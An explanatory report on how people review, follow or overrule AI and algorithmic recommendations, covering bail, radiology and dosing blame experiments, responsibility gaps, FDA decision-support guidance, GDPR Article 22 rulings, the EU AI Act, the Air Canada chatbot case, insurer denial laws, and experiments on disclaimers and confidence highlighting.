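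Overruling the algorithm does not necessarily show good judgement. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that judges would not look worse merely for being more lenient. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they estimated it from the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges.

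In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they put more weight on factors the algorithm did not consider, such as mental health and drug use, while the judges who did worse put more weight on demographic factors, including race.

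The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they released fewer of the other defendants. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid case. Discussing a similar finding, Albright suggests that such a case may also remind judges of the consequences they would face for a bad release.

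These results weaken the argument for withholding recommendations. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, people who follow advice too closely waste useful information of their own. If most reviewers use their own information badly, following the advice more closely would improve their decisions. But the 90% figure covers all kinds of overrides, and judges may do better in the uncertain cases where McLaughlin and Spiess would withhold recommendations.

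### Rejecting advice to look skilled

Reputation can also give people a reason to reject good advice. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who forecasts an outcome with an algorithm's help while a manager tries to judge the worker's skill. The algorithm is more accurate than unskilled workers but less accurate than skilled ones, so ideally only skilled workers would override it.

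An arrangement in which only skilled workers override the algorithm cannot last. Suppose skilled workers are right 80% of the time, the algorithm 70% and unskilled workers 60%, and half of all workers are skilled. A skilled worker would disagree with the algorithm in 38% of cases. A manager who saw an override would be certain that the worker was skilled, even if the worker's forecast proved wrong. A manager who saw agreement would put the chance that the worker was skilled at only 38%. Unskilled workers would therefore start overriding the algorithm too, to appear skilled, and some of their overrides would replace a better forecast with a worse one.

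Weitzner cites research by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised advice, and suggests that reputational concerns may partly explain why bail judges' overrides are poor. The model fits bail less well than forecasting because it assumes that the manager eventually learns the right answer in every case, and nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Judges facing re-election were also more likely to follow recommendations to detain, whereas a wish to display independent skill would have made them less likely to do so.

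Fear of blame is likely to be stronger when only one kind of mistake comes to light, while the wish to look skilled is likely to be stronger when both kinds do. Software review falls between these cases. A flaw that goes live may cause a visible failure, but an engineer who blocks a good change will probably hear from the colleague who wrote it. If her managers investigate only the failures, she has more reason to accept an "approved" label than to challenge it.

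## Who is blamed when a person follows or overrules the AI?

Reviewers may follow an AI because they expect less blame if things go wrong, but other people might not blame them any less. Researchers have tested this mostly by asking members of the public to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit. Those experiments measure attributed responsibility (the blame that others assign), which can differ from felt responsibility (the blame that people accept for themselves) and deserved responsibility (the blame that the facts justify). An engineer with ten seconds to check each software change may feel guilty about a flaw she missed, and her employer may dismiss her for it, even though nobody could have found it in ten seconds.

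### Missing what the AI found

In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two malpractice suits. The radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case and an abnormality in a patient's chest in the other. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

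Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the story mentioned no AI. Half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but it looked much worse when the AI had correctly flagged the scan. Some of the extra blame may be fair, since the flag gave the radiologist a specific reason to look again. An AI that wrongly cleared the scan gave the radiologist little or no protection from blame. The drop from 56% to 50% could easily be due to chance, with roughly 270 people in each group.

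Telling jurors the AI's false omission rate gave the radiologist more protection. When the AI had also missed the bleed and jurors knew this rate, only a third sided with the patient. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is perfect, and sympathize more with radiologists who contradict it once they learn it isn't. That doesn't explain why the rate also helped a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. Perhaps a low rate makes a missed bleed look unusually hard to find.

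The same team later tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old emergency patient whose brain scan an AI had correctly flagged for bleeding. The radiologist missed the bleeding, and the patient received a drug that made it worse and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

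After a single read, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after a double read. The 53% is close to the 56% from the earlier experiment in which the radiologist used no AI. Comparing two experiments is risky, but the double read seems to have removed most of the extra blame for contradicting the AI.

The experiment doesn't show whether jurors gave the radiologist credit for forming a first opinion without the AI or just for looking twice. It also doesn't show whether a double read would help a radiologist whose AI had also missed the bleed (AJMC, 2026).

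### When either choice can do harm

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) examined how people judge a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI's advice on a drug dose. A radiologist who doubts an all-clear can usually order another test, but a doctor choosing a dose has no such cautious option, because either dose might harm the patient. Each of 2,000 American adults read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

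Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new samples of American and German adults. They added German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table gives the average ratings, where higher numbers mean less blame.

| Dose given, and the AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
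|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, AI advised the higher dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Higher dose, AI agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Higher dose, AI advised the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In all four samples, people thought it more reasonable to accept advice to give the standard dose than to reject it. Tacconelli and colleagues found that when the AI recommended the higher dose, people judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable. Tobia and colleagues also counted the two as equivalent, but their test allowed for a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or nearly a full point on the scale. People in their sample rated accepting the higher-dose advice 0.54 points more reasonable than rejecting it, a small but statistically significant difference.

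A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI and normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates these two effects. Among the Americans in 2020, doctors were rated 1.22 points better when the AI agreed with them, whichever dose they gave, and 0.68 points better when they gave the standard dose, whatever the AI advised. Rejecting advice to give an unusual dose therefore did not reduce the blame, because the gain from giving the standard dose was smaller than the loss from disagreeing with the AI.

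By 2023, the AI's agreement raised Americans' ratings of the doctor by only 0.42 points, and use of the standard dose raised them by 0.29. The drop from the earlier survey doesn't prove that attitudes changed, because the two surveys used different panels and slightly different questions. But the earlier figure may be a poor guide to how strongly jurors would react now. In Germany, the AI's agreement clearly raised physicians' ratings only when the doctor had used the higher dose, and other adults' ratings only when the doctor had used the standard one.

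Participants in both experiments read a short story, whereas real jurors would also hear from opposing experts. The patient was always harmed, so nobody rated a doctor who had overruled the AI and saved her. The results show how following the AI affects blame after a bad outcome, but not whether following or overruling it makes a bad outcome less likely.

### How much blame the adviser takes

Following advice can also reduce the punishment for a deliberate choice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while a charity received the other 40. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or another person, which encouraged one choice or the other. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish these choices, and each point spent took three from the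 person who had chosen.

Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice. They spent about a fifth less (4.34) if the person had followed selfish advice, and 13% more (6.12) if the person had ignored generous advice. Whether the advice came from a human or from GPT-4 made no detectable difference.

Leib and colleagues also asked evaluators to divide responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the adviser). When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for GPT-4. The gap was statistically significant but small, and it came from an exploratory analysis. For both advisers, evaluators placed most of the responsibility on the decision-maker.

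The gap was larger when a person and an AI worked as a team and nobody knew which of them had caused the error. Four studies with about 1,800 participants in total described a bank's lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*). On a 100-point scale, participants held a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did this even when asked to imagine being the human member.

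Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as less free to act otherwise, which may explain why they blamed the human more. The researchers did not preregister the studies, which used imagined errors.

Some people blame the AI itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for harms such as an AI system deleting a company's data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked all of them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

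In 71 of the 97 cases where jurors had blamed the AI, they moved at least some of its share to the user or the victim. Much of this was ordinary rescaling of the remaining shares. Three jurors had each assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another kept the other shares in proportion, which gave the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The third cut the company's share to 30% and gave the victim 25% and the user 45%.

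Blame shifted towards the user or victim by more than simple rescaling would explain in 26 of 95 cases. The users in these stories had prompted an AI rather than approved its work, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reviewers. Still, it suggests that reviewers may receive some of the blame for a company's AI.

### What this gives the reviewer reason to do

Overruling a correct AI warning made the radiologist look much worse, while agreeing with the AI when it wrongly reported no problem did little to help her. A radiologist who wants to avoid blame therefore has good reason to act on warnings, even ones she doubts.

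Adapting the bail calculation shows how this might change her decisions. Suppose a needless follow-up test causes her 1 unit of trouble and a missed bleed causes her *C* units, where *C* is 100 times the share of jurors who would side against her. She is then better off clearing a scan only when the chance of a bleed is below 1/(*C* + 1).

| The AI's output | Cost to her of a missed bleed (*C*) | She clears the scan if the chance of a bleed is below |
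|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56 | 1.75% |
| All-clear | 50 | 1.96% |
| Warning | 75 | 1.32% |

Suppose that after considering everything, including the AI's output, she puts the chance of a bleed at 1.5%. She would clear the scan if the AI had cleared it or if she had no AI, but she would order more tests if the AI had flagged it, even though her estimate of the risk is the same in each case. The units are invented, and few missed bleeds reach a jury, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

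Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, describes the same incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He argues that radiologists have reason not to disagree with the AI, and that patients face anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result. But if the AI's warning is right, a radiologist who defers to it can catch a bleed they would otherwise have missed.

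An "approved" label on a software change is closer to the all-clear. If an engineer's managers reacted like these jurors, accepting the label would do little to protect her from blame when a flaw went live, even if she had expected more protection. None of these experiments varied the wording of the AI's output, so they don't show whether "approved" would protect her more than "no flaws found".

Many doctors don't expect to escape blame by following an AI. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatric Medicine*, one doctor said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, the psychiatrist would still be at fault. Others worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with the AI. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear the legal responsibility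 for an AI's harmful result, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### Feeling responsible without a choice

A reviewer who can only click "approve" may stop feeling responsible for the result. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI blocked those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. The drone always crashed in the last emergency.

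People who had only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people who had two, four or six, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. The other three groups did not differ significantly, so a choice between two actions seems to have been enough for people to feel responsible.

That feeling poorly reflected the blame they deserved. Every action in the last emergency led to a crash, so people with two options had no more power to prevent it than people with one. A designer could therefore make reviewers feel more responsible by adding a second button, without giving them any more control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

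### Who deserves the blame

Faas and colleagues use two conditions that philosophers commonly set for deserved responsibility. The person's actions must have contributed to the harm, and they must have understood the situation well enough to know what was at stake. A reviewer who approves a bad item usually meets the first condition. Whether she meets the second depends on how much time, information and skill she had.

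Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes her argument that the main causes lay in how the crew and the automation interacted, which no certification covered. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, so only the pilots were left to blame. The same could happen to a reviewer whose AI tool has passed its tests. The paper's example is a nurse who must check a chatbot's advice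 and is blamed when she fails to notice that it has recommended a dangerous drug.

The lending experiments fit Elish's account, because participants held the human more responsible even though the facts did not justify it. The radiology experiments support the account less clearly. A radiologist who examines a scan and overrules a correct warning has considerable control over the result, so blaming that person is not obviously a mistake.

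Andreas Matthias pointed out in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can behave in ways neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control. If responsibility requires control, he argued, nobody may deserve the blame for some of the harm these machines do. Society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

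Elish's claim about whom people blame is compatible with Matthias's claim about who deserves blame. If nobody clearly deserves the blame for a harm, people may be especially likely to blame whoever was closest to it.

One reply to Matthias is that a professional who signs off a decision has accepted the duty to check it. On this view, the responsibility gap closes because the reviewer is responsible for the checking, even if she couldn't predict what the AI would do. *Find the Gap* makes a related point about a doctor who misses a diagnosis without AI and cannot explain why. The doctor must still answer for the mistake, so not understanding how an error arose doesn't remove responsibility, although the doctor may have a good excuse.

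This distinction between having to answer and deserving blame is useful for reviewers. LoDuca had to answer for the invented cases in the Avianca filing, and he had no good excuse, because he could have looked them up before he signed. An engineer who must approve 600 software changes in two hours has 12 seconds for each. She must answer for a missed flaw too, but the lack of time is a strong excuse, and it points to the manager who set the quota. Signing does not oblige her to do the impossible, though she might deserve some blame for signing if she could safely have refused.

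Sometimes there is no better reason to hold one person responsible than another. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* builds on John Danaher's proposal that people should then accept responsibility themselves instead of passing it on. That could give an injured patient someone to turn to. But a reviewer under pressure from an employer may have little choice about accepting it, and the proposal would then produce the crumple zone that Elish describes.

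The wording of an output affects who is blamed because it affects what the reviewer knows. If a tool prints "verified" when it has checked nothing, a reviewer who reasonably believes the label has a better excuse than one who read "not checked", and more of the responsibility belongs to whoever chose the word. The excuse is weaker if the reviewer could easily have checked the output or already knew that the label was unreliable.

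## Does the law go by the label or by the effect of an output?

A company that sells AI can call its output "advice" or "decision support" and leave the formal decision to someone else. Doing so can spare the company a regulator's scrutiny under American medical-device law, but it makes little difference under European data protection law when the person who formally decides nearly always follows the output.

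### Recommendations and directives in medicine

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease generally has to meet the FDA's rules for medical devices, which can include a review before sale. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA (2026) guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, sets out the four criteria that such software must meet:

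1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or published guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any one of these criteria remains a device. A tool that checks brain scans for bleeding is therefore a device, whatever wording its output uses, because it analyses an image.

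The third criterion separates recommendations from directives. The FDA accepts information and options that "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A list of treatments meets the criterion, even if the software ranks them, but a single named drug does not. A hurried doctor might prescribe the same drug whether the software named it alone or ranked it first of three.

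The FDA relaxed this line on 6 January 2026, in guidance that replaced its 2022 version. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends not to enforce the device rules. The software is still legally a device because it fails the third criterion, so the FDA could resume enforcement without a change to the statute. The guidance includes paired examples of what the policy covers.

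| The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | The FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk over the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |
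| Drafts a report with a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself |

In the last three rows, both versions could print the same words. The FDA distinguishes them by the data they use and the urgency of the decision. But according to an analysis in the National Law Review, the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. Developers will presumably have to judge this first, and a reviewing clinician is supposed to check it.

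The revision also moved automation bias and time pressure, which the 2022 guidance treated as reasons why software might fail the third criterion, to the fourth. The FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion.

Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes the removal of urgency from the third criterion as expanding what software can do without becoming a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's approach to urgent decisions remains the same. Covington's reading is more convincing because software must meet all four criteria, so software that failed because of urgency still fails when urgency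 is moved to another criterion. The move may even make the new policy on software that names a single treatment stricter than it would otherwise be. Such software escapes enforcement only if it meets the other criteria, so an urgent recommendation still falls under the device rules.

The fourth criterion treats automation bias mainly as a result of too little time and information. The FDA recommends that developers describe how they built and tested the algorithm, and that the output identify missing or unexpected patient data. A clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation may still not do so, and the written rationales in the MIT Solve experiment did not improve screeners' decisions. The FDA says that developers may need to test usability "in some cases", but it sets no standard for how often clinicians must catch the software's errors. The test depends much more on what the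 developer intends and designs the software to do than on its measured effect on clinicians.

The exemption determines only whether the developer must answer to the FDA. An injured patient can sue the doctor for negligence whether or not the software counts as a device. Calling the product "decision support" can therefore reduce the developer's obligations without changing the doctor's.

### When a credit score is the decision

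Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid, since a company could have its software produce a score and let someone else make the decision.

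SCHUFA, a German credit agency, relied on that division of labour. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

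In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with poor scores. The score therefore played a "determining role", even though a bank made the final decision.

The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the score was reached. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information. It also makes such scoring unlawful unless a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

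In this case the Court went by the effect of the output rather than its label, but the ruling depends on the facts. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. A lender that treated a score as one factor among many might fall outside the ruling.

How closely people follow an output is also an imperfect measure of its effect, as the Kentucky bail cases showed. Judges there rejected the recommendation so often that a court might well conclude it played no determining role, although it changed the outcome for many defendants.

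### When human involvement is more than a formality

Austrian courts have had to apply the ruling to a public body whose staff made the final decisions. The Austrian employment service, AMS, developed a tool called AMAS that estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which affected the support they could get. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the lowest group could not get expensive specialised training. The data protection authority banned the tool in August 2020, before AMS could make its use compulsory.

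A lower court overturned the ban that December, partly because advisers made the final decision and had training and instructions not to accept the result without question. Austria's highest administrative court disagreed in Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. The judges pointed out that SCHUFA's lenders also had the final say. Training might show that advisers did not rely solely on the tool, but the tool could still be decisive. They sent the case back because the lower court had not established what else advisers considered or how much weight they gave it.

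In September 2025 the lower court again ruled for AMS, this time after looking more closely at the advisers' role. PPC Land lists the features that persuaded it:

- Advisers interviewed each job seeker before assessing their prospects.
- They could override the tool, and had to do so if their own assessment differed.
- They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a colleague to check it.
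- The software could not overwrite their corrections.
- Offices monitored whether advisers were routinely accepting its results.

The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations without using their own discretion. The court found no indication that AMS advisers would do so, given their instructions and the controls. Those safeguards are a reasonable guide to how AMS meant the tool to work, but weak evidence of how advisers would have behaved. The experiments described earlier suggest that people who are free to reject a recommendation often follow it anyway. It would be better to measure how often advisers corrected wrong classifications and whether they left right ones alone. AMS is unlikely to supply that evidence, because it never introduced the tool nationwide and its head said after the ruling that it would not revive the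 project, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports.

The Austrian court's list resembles the guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, under which human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 likewise treats a decision with no meaningful human involvement as solely automated.

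The European rules would not usually cover a software change, because they protect people from decisions about themselves, such as refusals of credit or work. If they did, an engineer with 12 seconds to review each change would struggle to meet the standard, even with full authority to reject changes.

Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, places a further limit on the SCHUFA ruling. A man wanted a credit agency to explain his score, which a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A poor score could have led the company to automatically refuse him payment by invoice or instalments. The lower court thought it enough that such scores were generally a decisive factor. The higher court set that judgment aside because the lower court had not identified any actual decision about the man that the score had shaped. A score's potential influence is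 therefore not enough, which could make explanations hard to get for people who do not know whether a company has turned them down because of a score.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include recruitment and assessing creditworthiness. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

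Article 14 also names automation bias, the possible tendency of overseers to over-rely on a system's output. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for a human decision. Calling an output a recommendation therefore does not remove the duty. But awareness is a modest requirement, and Article 14 does not prohibit words such as "approved" or set a minimum for how many errors overseers must catch.

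Article 6 of the Act gives providers more reason to play down the role of their systems. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions, as when it only performs a preparatory task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Providers first assess for themselves whether a system qualifies, so a company could describe a tool as preparatory when its users treat the result as final. The legal test is still whether the tool materially influences decisions, so the description alone should not protect the company if a regulator investigates.

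None of these duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay is partly because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers could use to show compliance.

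### A wrong assurance to a customer

Usually no one reviews what a chatbot tells the public. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. Air Canada's actual policy, which the answer linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

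Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he rejected it. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

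Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy through the link. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. He ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages.

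The Moffatt decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. But it shows how much depends on whether the person relying on an assurance has a duty to check it. Moffatt had no such duty when he relied on the airline's statements about its own fares, whereas the lawyers in the Avianca case were professionally obliged to check their citations. A reviewer whose job is to test an AI's output is closer to the lawyers than to Moffatt.

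### Denials reserved for clinicians

American health insurers use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Several states now treat approvals and denials differently. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. Texas's SB 815, also in force since 2025, bars an automated system from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly".

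These prohibitions do not cover approvals, so an insurer can let its software approve requests without a clinician confirming them. The difference reflects who is harmed by a mistake. A wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, although unnecessary treatment can also harm patients, while a wrong denial can leave someone without care. The insurer therefore has more reason of its own to prevent wrong approvals than wrong denials.

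The weakness of such a rule is that a clinician can sign a denial without making the decision. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of its process. A doctor could not consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so the same practice would be hard to reconcile with California's new law. But patients cannot see how long a doctor spent on their denial, so enforcement depends on regulators inspecting insurers' records.

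The Texas wording may go further, because a program has arguably made part of the decision when a doctor follows its recommendation to deny. On a narrower reading, no decision is made until the doctor accepts the recommendation. SCHUFA made that argument and lost, but a Texas court does not have to follow the European ruling.

### The dispute over mandatory human review

Most of these laws are based on the assumption that a human reviewer makes an automated decision safer. Ben Green challenges that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies worldwide. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials be able to overrule the machine, and others try to make oversight meaningful through training or explanations.

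Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably improve when they receive explanations. Requiring human oversight therefore gives governments a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm, point to the official who has the final say, and avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's vendor can blame that official, whose position Elish called the moral crumple zone.

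Much of the evidence since then supports Green's doubts about reviewers' abilities. Clinicians followed racially biased recommendations about crisis calls, and most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But his argument is strongest against rules that treat a reviewer's presence as proof of safety, and less persuasive as a reason to remove the reviewer, because doing so does not fix a flawed algorithm.

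There are also good reasons to keep a person involved. AMAS did not consider debts, addiction or housing problems, which an adviser could learn about in an interview. The few bail judges who outperformed the algorithm seem to have used information of this kind. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that correcting errors is only one reason to involve people. A person can also explain a decision, treat someone with dignity, or slow down a process that would otherwise move too fast. A rule that only a doctor may deny care could protect patients by slowing denials, even if the doctor rarely spotted the software's mistakes. That protection would nearly disappear if the doctor spent only 1.2 seconds on each denial.

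The objection about blame depends partly on how the law assigns liability. Lawmakers can require human review and still hold the company liable for the result. The SCHUFA ruling imposed duties on the company behind the score even though a lender made the final decision. The danger Green describes is greatest where the law accepts a signature as proof of oversight and requires nothing more of whoever chose the tool.

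Green's own proposal would still allow human review, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show with evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review that case before the agency proceeded. For a tool that prints "approved", the agency would have to test whether its reviewers, with their usual workload, actually catch the items that the tool has wrongly approved. This study would be expensive, and a small agency that could not afford it might give up a useful tool. A lighter version could apply only to decisions that do serious harm when they are wrong, such as denying medical care or keeping someone in jail.

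## Do disclaimers, confidence indicators and reworded labels reduce over-reliance?

Changing the words on a reviewer's screen is cheaper than improving the AI or hiring more reviewers. A company can add a disclaimer, mark the doubtful parts of an answer, or replace "safe" with a fuller statement. In experiments, disclaimers and markings have reduced over-reliance in some tasks but not in others, and they have sometimes made people reject good advice more often. No known experiment has tested a full replacement for a word such as "safe".

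### Three remedies on the same questions

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 American crowd workers answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, and estimate the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was wrong about half the time.

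A control group saw plain advice with an explanation. A second group saw the same advice followed by a standing disclaimer, which reminded them to verify it because the AI might not know their full situation. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model was unsure about, in red if their probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. A fourth group read advice that implied an answer without stating it. For the jars, the advice left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to do it themselves.

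The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the AI disagreed with their first answer.

| Advice | Switched to wrong advice (over-reliance) | Did not switch to right advice (under-reliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Answer implied | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and implied answers clearly reduced over-reliance. They also seemed to increase under-reliance, though this could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between the two. People in the control group followed correct advice 1.17 times as often as wrong advice, and the disclaimer raised that ratio to 1.62.

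The disclaimer's success could easily be a fluke, because it was the only significant result among 12 comparisons with the control group, and only modestly significant. None of the remedies significantly improved the ratio on the jar estimates, which the researchers scored in three ways, depending on how far a person had to move towards the AI's figure to count as relying on it. The groups' final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly either.

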